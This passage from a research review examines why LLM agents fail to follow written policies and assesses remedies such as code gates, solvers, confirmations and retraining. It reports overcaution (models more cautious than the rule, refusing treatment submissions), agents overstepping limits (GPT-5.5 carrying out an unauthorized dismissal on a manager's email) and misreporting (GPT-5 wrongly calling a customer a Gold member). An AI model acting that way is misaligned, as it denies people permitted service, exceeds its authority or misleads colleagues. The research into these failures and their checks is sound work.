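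Misapplications like this accounted for 33% of the model's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of them were more cautious than the rule. If the model had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, the rate fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason, this kind of mistake made up only 8% of classifiable errors.

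Once Haiku 4.5 had stated a decision, its action differed from that decision in only 0.7% of cases. When Wang instead used a program to infer the decision from the model's free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 26%, because the model often mentioned several options before settling on one.

That result calls for caution about a finding in cancer care. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1% to 9.1% of treatment questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. Some of these models may have mentioned the step and rejected it. In other cases, models named an acceptable treatment but then asked for more information instead of choosing it, which seems to be a failure to commit.

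### Noticing a problem and responding badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates noticing a problem from responding to it in a longer task. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Each week it reads reports on sales, freight prices, ports and suppliers, writes down what it thinks is happening, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes at least three weeks, air freight costs $15 per unit and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden conditions, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, affect the outcome, and the agent must infer them from the reports.

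Deb and Krishnan compared each agent with two programs. One orders up to a fixed target and ignores every warning sign. The other sees the same reports as the agent and uses them to calculate the probability of each hidden condition before it orders. The skill score is

skill = (cost of the simple program − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple program − cost of the informed program)

In one scenario, the simple program, which ignored every warning, spent $9,101, the informed program spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. The model saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which is a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means that the agent spent more than the simple program.

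Each model ran once on each of 50 scenarios. The last two columns of the table give the share of weeks with a hidden problem in which the agent ran short of stock.

| Model | Problems noticed | Skill score | Shortages when it named the problem | Shortages when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
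| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models noticed problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but some models had much higher costs than others. Shortages were more common when the agent had named the problem because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages.

Agents responded too weakly in some scenarios and too strongly in others. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, although many were stuck behind the congestion. It stopped ordering by sea and ended the run with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure but ordered 80 units when weekly demand was about 20 and 117 were already on the way. It also paid for air freight.

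Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at inferring the state of the world. But an agent that has identified a problem must still derive two estimates, how long the problem will last and how many units will arrive in time, before it knows what to order. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of these estimates wrong, so it failed to work out the right order rather than failing to act on it. The informed program also had the exact probabilities behind each hidden condition, whereas the models had only a verbal description.

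### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with almost no room for such uncertainty. The model, gpt-oss-20b, receives a text map of a small maze. Moving one square at a time, it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal.

Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to estimate where the model represents itself as being. They also used its past moves to infer how much it values each square. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move for its estimated position. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the model places itself on square A and a 20% chance for square B. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving up is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. Moving right then has an expected value of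 0.8 and moving up 0.2, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned, but the probes' estimates of its position became less certain. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the moves more consistent with the model's information without making that information more precise.

However, the measure relies on inferred values that were weak predictors of the model's moves. They predicted only 29% of its moves in new positions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. If the researchers have misjudged what the model values, a sensible move can look like a gap.

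In a test that does not depend on those values, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model six questions about its surroundings while it reasoned. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three documented cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then moved into the wall anyway.

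A single sentence added to the model's reasoning could change its move. When the researchers added a statement that its second-choice move was correct, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its original move, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Opus 4.8's unsupported statement that U005 was the controller may have had a similar effect on the rest of its reasoning.

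### Skipped calls and ignored results

Models rarely ignore a lookup's result if they have to use it immediately. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, each requiring one tool call. The tool returned an invented value that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result.

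Of the 19 models, 17 ignored the result of a call in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. Two older Llama 3.1 models did so more often, the larger in 11.2% of tasks and the smaller in 30.4%. Skipped calls were much more common, and only the smaller Llama model ignored results more often than it skipped calls. Grok 4.3, the best model overall, failed to make a valid call in 11.8% of tasks and ignored the result in 1.7%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 15.6% and 4.4%.

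A model may skip a tool call even when it recognises that it needs one. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that always required a tool, and compared whether they judged that they needed one with whether they called it. The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning judged correctly 43 percentage points more often than it made a correct call. In the version with reasoning, the difference was 2 points.

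Both studies used simpler tasks than HANDBOOK.md. In Soni's tasks, the answer immediately follows the lookup, and nobody in the conversation asks for anything that the result forbids. The low rates show that most models can use a result that contradicts their expectations, but not that they will still follow it after 20 more steps or when a manager's order conflicts with it.

### Which explanation fits the failures?

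A competing request is the most direct explanation for the unauthorized dismissal. GPT-5.5 had found the rule and determined that the authorization was missing, but a senior manager told it by email to proceed. In the airline case, GPT-5 repeated the customer's claim to be a Gold member instead of the status it had read in her profile. Agents can't just ignore emails, because some contain valid instructions. In the exit-interview task, the person who wrote the university's procedure changes the rules by email, and the agent has to follow the change. Agents must therefore work out who is entitled to override the policy.

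A general tendency to complete tasks may make agents more likely to comply with such requests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents' success rate was, on average, 21 percentage points higher when they should act than when they should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 91.7% of cases that called for action and 43.6% of those that called for restraint. But models are not always biased towards action. Haiku 4.5 was too cautious at poker, and in χ-Bench GPT-5.5 refused to submit treatment requests when it was uncertain.

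There is less evidence that agents forget the rule. Panavas and colleagues list the loss of rule details over long runs among their findings, but none of the cases they describe shows it. Failing agents found the handbook, quoted it and cited the relevant sections. GPT-5.5 searched for authorization from the two people named in the rule, so it still had that detail. The pharmacy case is less clear, because Gemini 3.5 Flash may have forgotten the six-month limit or never applied it. Agents also skip checks under τ-bench's policies, which are only a few pages long, so these failures don't require a long document, though length may make them more frequent.

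Reasoning that overturns a correct finding explains the $7,500 item well, but there is no estimate of how often this happens. Mouseli and Moayedi's study of file locks makes this explanation plausible, because their model's actions followed its written reasoning even when that reasoning was wrong. The study also suggests that when a model seems to act against what it knows, it has in some cases changed its conclusion shortly before acting.

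The remaining explanation is that models do not reliably act on their correct conclusions. The clearest evidence for this is the moves into walls and the dismissal. Wang's results suggest a narrower version, at least for poker. Haiku 4.5 nearly always did what it had decided, so its errors came mainly from how it used the facts and the rule to reach a decision. GPT-5.5 may have gone wrong at a similar step when it went from "there is no authorization" to "carry out the dismissal".

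Panavas and colleagues did not count how many failures fit each pattern, so HANDBOOK.md can't show which explanation matters most. Small changes to the dismissal task could help separate the explanations. If an agent dismissed the employee equally often whether the order came from the vice-president or the HR director, the authorization rule would not be affecting its actions. If the failure disappeared when the handbook was replaced with a single page containing that rule, the handbook's length would be the likely cause. If an agent with the one-page policy still reported that nobody had authorized the dismissal and then carried it out, neither a missing fact nor a forgotten rule could explain the failure.

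## Which remedies work, and for which step?

Most remedies repair only one step. A tested function can compute a patient's BMI correctly, but it doesn't help the agent choose the right clause. A program that blocks wrong enrolments doesn't help a patient whom the agent wrongly refuses. Better search improves the first step, finding the policy, but agents still failed most of the banking tasks even with exactly the right documents, so most of the room for improvement is in the later steps.

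### Code for the derived quantity

An agent that can run code can send arithmetic such as 95 / 1.78² to a tool, but it still has to choose the formula and the inputs, get the units right and decide how to round.

A function that developers have tested beforehand can take over more of this work. For example, a BMI function that needs only a patient's identifier can find the latest valid weight, convert feet to metres and round as the clinic intends, so the agent has fewer chances to pick a wrong input. The agent must still recognise that the clause calls for this function and apply the clause to the result. This approach also requires developers to write and maintain a function for every quantity in the policy.

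*CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such functions. Its benchmark covers 63 clinical concepts that agents must work out from a Boston hospital's intensive-care records. Some concepts build on others. To decide whether a patient has sepsis, for example, an agent needs evidence of a suspected infection and an organ-failure score, which itself combines several measurements. Level 1 contains the 34 concepts that depend on no others, level 2 the 17 concepts one layer above them, and level 3+ the 12 concepts with more layers beneath them.

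With only a tool for querying the database, all eight models in the main comparison scored 14 to 21 percentage points lower on the deepest concepts than on level 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best overall, fell from 58.4% to 41.1%.

Ossowski and colleagues then had Qwen3.5-27B write a function for each concept. The model read clinical guidelines, explored the database, and could reuse functions it had already written for simpler concepts. A separate agent used each new function to answer about 100 questions with known answers. If the agent got at least 90% right, the procedure added the function to the library. Otherwise, the model received the errors and tried again. If no version reached 90%, the procedure kept the best one.

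The table shows how a small Qwen model with four billion parameters did on new questions with and without this library. The third method, fine-tuning, trained the model on example questions instead. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3+ | Fall from level 1 to 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries only | 44.9 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
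| Fine-tuning | 57.1 | 36.5 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| Library of functions | 51.2 | 41.5 | 34.1 | 17.1 |

The library helped at every level, while fine-tuning helped mainly with the simplest concepts. But accuracy still fell almost as steeply with depth when the model had the library, possibly because a function for a deep concept can inherit errors from the functions it calls. The model also still had to choose a function and interpret its output. Averaging the level scores over all concepts gives similar results for fine-tuning (46%) and the library (45%), although the paper reports an overall score of 40.5% for fine-tuning.

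Writing the library took about 20 hours of GPU time per concept. Afterwards, the small model used 23% fewer tokens per question. The remedy depends as much on the 100 or so known answers as on the code, because they show the model which definition this hospital uses, but they may not reveal an error that affects only rare cases.

The library also improved most models' decisions in a second test, in which agents monitored patients for 48 hours and decided every four hours whether to escalate care. That result is hard to interpret because escalation was the right answer at 77% of the decision points. An agent that always escalated would have done about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 76.2% without the library.

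### How a gate stops a forbidden action

A gate is ordinary program code that checks a proposed tool call against a rule and can block it before it runs. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and never for more than the customer paid. On 10 April, a customer asks for $80 back on a pair of shoes and says they arrived last week. The agent believes her, and the following happens:

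1. The agent proposes a call to refund $80 on her order.
2. The gate intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool and selects the rule for refunds.
3. It looks up the order in the shop's database, which gives a price of $80 and a delivery date of 3 March.
4. It evaluates the rule's predicate, a condition that is either true or false. Here the predicate is that no more than 30 days have passed since delivery and that the refund is no larger than the price. Since 38 days have passed, it is false.
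5. The gate blocks the call, so the refund tool never runs and no money moves.
6. It returns a message in place of the tool's result: "Refund refused: delivered 38 days ago, limit 30 days."

The gate did the lookup the agent had skipped, computed the derived quantity and compared it with the limit, without relying on what the customer said or on the agent's reasoning. The agent can now explain the refusal or offer something else the policy allows.

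Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for a corrected version of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The gates checked cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not read. They raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%.

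Nearly all the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 trials, while agents without gates solved it in at most one, because the gate checked the booking instead of relying on what the customer said.

The gates varied widely in quality. When Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the reference solution, all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were justified, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate stopped a call that the reference solution makes. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. Their removal test supports this only weakly, since removing that gate from a set of five lowered the success rate by just two points. Removing any one of the other four raised it by three to six points, so some of the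 gates probably did harm.

Two further tests covered cases where gates should make little difference. τ-bench's retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, and on eight retail tasks the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The difference could be chance, and a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls explains much of it. On BFCL, a general test of tool calls, a gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks and scores barely changed. Gates therefore help when the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden request.

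GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new requests.

Checks that rely on incomplete information usually raise some false alarms, as the baggage gate did. Althoubi (2026) measured this effect for computer commands in *Look Before You Leap*. Checking a command's syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the invalid commands and never flagged a valid one. Adding a check of each option against the program's help text caught 95.8% but also flagged 10% of valid commands, because the help texts had gaps. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when it fails an exact check, and giving a warning when it fails any other. By the same logic, a shop's gate could block a refund based on the delivery date but only warn the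 agent when the rule depends on how one reads a customer's message.

### Translating a policy into checks

Writing every gate by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it in several ways.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) turns the airline policy into logical constraints. A solver, a program that determines whether constraints can all be true together, checks each proposed tool call against them. If a call contradicts the policy, the solver blocks it, and the agent receives the conflicting constraints and can try again up to three times.

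The translation was the hard part. In the first attempt, a language model wrote the constraints directly and produced code with syntax errors and undefined symbols. In the second, it used the error messages to repair the code, which then ran but left out many rules. The third attempt used a commercial translation tool from Amazon that covered about 95% of the policy, but many of the rules were too loose. One rule allowed an agent to cancel a booking less than 24 hours old but did not forbid cancelling an older one, so the solver allowed the cancellation of a three-day-old booking. Human readers would infer that prohibition, but it has to be written out for a solver. For the final version, Winston and colleagues improved the prompts and corrected the constraints by hand.

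With GPT-4.1 as the agent, wrong calls fell from about half of all data-changing calls to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct calls, and its success rate on single trials rose only slightly. Its results became more consistent, with success falling by 26% between pass^1 and pass^4 instead of 40%. A language model still had to extract values such as the booking time from the conversation, and if it extracted a wrong value, the solver reasoned correctly from that wrong value.

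ToolGuard, which Rabinovich and colleagues used to find near misses, has a language model write ordinary code instead. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) built it. For each tool, the model writes a program that checks calls against the policy, and invents examples of compliant and violating calls. ToolGuard turns these examples into tests and rewrites the program until it passes them. Zwerdling and colleagues then scored the programs on 61 additional tests written by people, and ran the programs as gates on τ-bench's airline tasks. But if the model misreads a clause the same way in both the examples and the program, the program can pass its tests and still enforce the wrong rule.

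Yu, Kim and Choi's own system, NOMOS, provides the best estimate of how often such translations go wrong. A language model extracted candidate rules from τ-bench's airline and retail policies, and a program checked each rule against the list of tools and the inputs they accept. It found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not have worked as written.

For example, the retail policy tells the agent to identify the customer at the start of a conversation. The extracted rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two lookup tools it needs to identify anyone, so no conversation could have got past it. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. A stronger model made a similar mistake with an identification rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

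Some wrong rules pass such a program's checks. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The rule extracted from it blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by testing the rule on recordings of successful conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

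The finished rules reduced violations by the agent, Google's open model Gemma 4 26B. The share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The agent also made fewer data-changing calls in the airline domain, 116 instead of 353. Even so, its airline results became more consistent, with significant gains in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4.

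### What happens after a block

A gate guarantees only that a forbidden call does not run. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept proposing forbidden calls and failed all five trials.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover. The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to write the parts of τ²-bench's three policies that a gate can enforce, and proved that their gate applies those rules exactly as written. Five open Qwen models then attempted the tasks without the gate, with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and with a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

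Agents met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions after a bare refusal, and 9.1% after a refusal with an explanation. Both figures are low partly because some actions should stay blocked, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. The average success rate was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant.

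These agents had less to gain from a gate than GPT-4o mini did. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without a gate, whereas Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked something in a third of runs. A gate can raise the success rate only if agents often fail by making forbidden changes.

Software can sometimes also suggest a permitted call. A search program found an allowed alternative for 88 of 252 calls that were blocked because they contained a wrong value, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the conversations had ended, so it is unclear how many more tasks the agents would have completed with its help.

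Every gate needs a rule that can be checked against recorded facts. The shop's database holds a delivery date, but it has no field that shows whether a courier was rude. The unauthorized dismissal in HANDBOOK.md falls in between. If the university kept authorizations in a database, a gate could require one from either of the two named people, but if authorizations arrive by email, a person or program must first interpret the email.

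Gates also can't add an action that the agent never proposes, so a customer with a valid claim may still leave without a refund. They don't correct what the agent tells people either. A gate on database changes would not have stopped GPT-5 from describing a regular airline customer as a Gold member in its note to a colleague.

### Confirmations and reminders before changes

Some checks need no formal version of the policy. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) concentrate such checks on actions that change data, which make up only 14% to 18% of an agent's steps in τ-bench. They found that each extra or missing data-changing call, relative to the reference solution, lowered the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, compared with 1% to 19% for calls that only read data. Part of this difference comes from τ-bench's grading, because an unnecessary lookup leaves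 the final database unchanged.

Before each change, SABER uses a second language model to describe the proposed call in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. The second model also inserts a short reminder of the relevant rules into the agent's reasoning. To stop the extra confirmations from filling the context window, it summarises old parts of the conversation and keeps only those that are relevant to the current request.

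Confirmation and reminders catch different mistakes. The customer in the refund example would notice if the agent had picked the wrong order, but she would confirm a refund that the policy forbids. The reminder of the 30-day limit might prevent that refund, provided the agent then checks the delivery date.

While testing SABER, Cuadron and colleagues found many faults in τ-bench. In one airline task, the reference solution gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanges an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. Some task instructions also left out necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to use. This affected 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. The researchers corrected both domains and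 released the result as τ-Bench Verified.

The table gives success rates on the original and corrected tasks, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Domain | Original | Original, with SABER | Corrected | Corrected, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Airline | 49.3 | 63.3 | 58.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 45.3 | 62.6 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 51.3 | 56.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
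| Qwen3-235B | Retail | 64.3 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 77.1 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 73.3 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

Correcting the airline tasks raised GPT-5's score by 34 points. SABER seemed to raise it by 17 points on the original tasks but by only three on the corrected ones. It may have helped the model cope with vague instructions in the original tasks, since asking the user can reveal which credit card to charge. Qwen3-235B, the weakest model on the corrected tasks, gained the most from SABER on them.

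With Qwen3-235B on the corrected airline tasks, reminders alone raised the success rate from 58% to 68%, confirmation alone raised it to 69%, and the two together raised it to 79%. In retail, each worked slightly better alone than in combination. The main drawback is that the user must answer a question before every change. A simulated customer always answers patiently, but a real one might start to confirm without reading.

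### Looking for evidence against an action

An agent can confirm everything it thought to check and still be wrong. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the guests. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation but misses a message in which one guest cancelled.

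Their method, BlackSwan, makes the agent search for such evidence before each action that changes data. The agent first states what the action should achieve. Before looking anything up, it then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, such as "someone on the list did not attend". Finally, it tests each suspicion using what it has already seen or further lookups. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent withholds the action and drafts another. Suspicions that it can neither confirm nor rule out don't block the action.

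Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, in which agents carry out requests across nine simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 58.4% of the time with no extra check and 84.7% with BlackSwan. They also rebuilt ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met. Their version reached 63.5%, while ACCORD's developers measured 69.8% in their own test.

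The gain depends on both looking for errors and listing them in advance. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, the success rate was 81.6% when the agent first listed possible errors and 76.0% when it first listed requirements to confirm. Without a list, the rate was about 73% whether the agent looked for errors or for confirmation. The list probably helps because an agent that raises doubts while testing them tends to raise ones it can easily dismiss. In HANDBOOK.md's finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 raised a correct doubt about who had approved a payment, then dismissed it. BlackSwan would have required it to settle that doubt from evidence, though nobody has tested the method on that task.

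BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the agent without checks, depending on the model, and withheld 54% of the actions it examined. Stronger models may gain less from it. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 77.5% of the harder tasks without BlackSwan and 83.5% with it.

Missing actions remained the most common error, because BlackSwan examines only the changes an agent proposes. An ambiguous request can also leave the agent in a loop, raising the same doubt about every new draft. The tests concerned what users wanted, not whether an action complied with a written policy. In the refund example, the agent might list "the order is more than 30 days old" as a suspicion and open the delivery record, but only if it had already found the 30-day rule.

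### Training a model on the rules

A developer can also train a model on a policy instead of putting the policy in every prompt. Liu and colleagues, who built the CC-Gen benchmark, developed a method for this called category-aware policy continued pretraining (CAP-CPT).

A language model first sorts the policy's statements by type and writes training material for each. It writes paraphrases and questions with answers for facts, example replies for rules about conduct, such as how to address a customer, and simulated cases for complex conditions. For an airline's baggage rules, it might take a passenger and a booking from the database and work out how many bags the passenger must pay for and what they cost. The agent's model then learns to predict all this text, much as it did in its original training, and afterwards trains on worked examples of whole tasks. When the agent is in use, its prompt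 contains a short identifier in place of the policy.

The table gives success rates on CC-Gen policies with five kinds of task, in percent. Both trained versions learned from 30,000 worked examples.

| Model | Nesting of rules | Policy in the prompt | Worked examples only | CAP-CPT and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4 | 59 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1 | 52 | 85 |
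| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

CAP-CPT helped most where conditions were deeply nested, and it made training much more effective when worked examples were scarce. With 1,000 examples, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's success rate at three levels of nesting from zero to 36%. But Qwen3-32B, which could already use the policy well, did slightly better with the policy in its prompt than after any of the training, so the only benefit for that model was a shorter prompt.

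The simulated cases contributed less than the overall gains suggest. Without them, Qwen3-32B's success rate at three levels of nesting fell from 47% to 44% with 30,000 worked examples, and from 16% to 9% with 1,000.

Qwen3-32B, trained on only 282 worked examples, solved 28.7% of tasks on τ-bench, compared with 27.0% with the policy in the prompt, and its inputs were about a third shorter. These percentages match 33 and 31 of the 115 retail tasks, so the gain may amount to two tasks.

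The method's main drawback is that it handles policy changes poorly. Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-32B new instructions that replaced some of the rules it had learned. At three levels of nesting, the trained model succeeded in at most 25% of tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. When the new instructions replaced the whole policy, the trained model succeeded in at most 8%. A company would therefore have to retrain its model whenever a rule changed, and until then the model might keep applying the old one. This makes the method a poor fit for rules that change regularly, such as monthly promotions or annual tax limits.

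### Comparing the remedies

The table lists the remedies. The results come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Step it repairs | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of tested functions | Gathering facts and computing | Accuracy on the deepest concepts rose from 26.3% to 34.1% (Ossowski and colleagues) | The agent must choose the right function, and accuracy still falls with depth |
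| Hand-written gates | Comparing and acting | Airline success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% (Reddy and colleagues) | Recorded facts must decide the rule, and a blocked agent may not finish |
| Solver | Comparing and acting | Wrong data-changing calls fell from about half to 29% (Winston and colleagues) | People had to correct the translation, and a model still extracts the facts |
| Gates translated by a model | Comparing and acting | Rule-breaking calls fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain (Yu and colleagues) | Many extracted rules are defective and need repair |
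| Confirmation and reminders | Recalling the rule and acting | Success on corrected airline tasks rose by 3 to 20 points (Cuadron and colleagues) | Users can confirm a forbidden action |
| Search for contrary evidence | Checking facts before acting | Success on harder AppWorld tasks rose from 58.4% to 84.7% (Oh and colleagues) | It costs up to 9.4 times as much, and its tests did not include written policies |
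| CAP-CPT | Recalling and applying complex rules | At three levels of nesting, success rose from 52% to 85% over worked examples alone (Liu and colleagues) | The model needs retraining when the policy changes |

A developer could combine several of these remedies. For the shop's refunds, one tested function could compute the days since delivery for both the agent and the gate, and a confirmation could catch a wrong order number that the gate would accept. But the gains would not simply add up, because a reminder, a search for contrary evidence and a gate might all prevent the same late refund.
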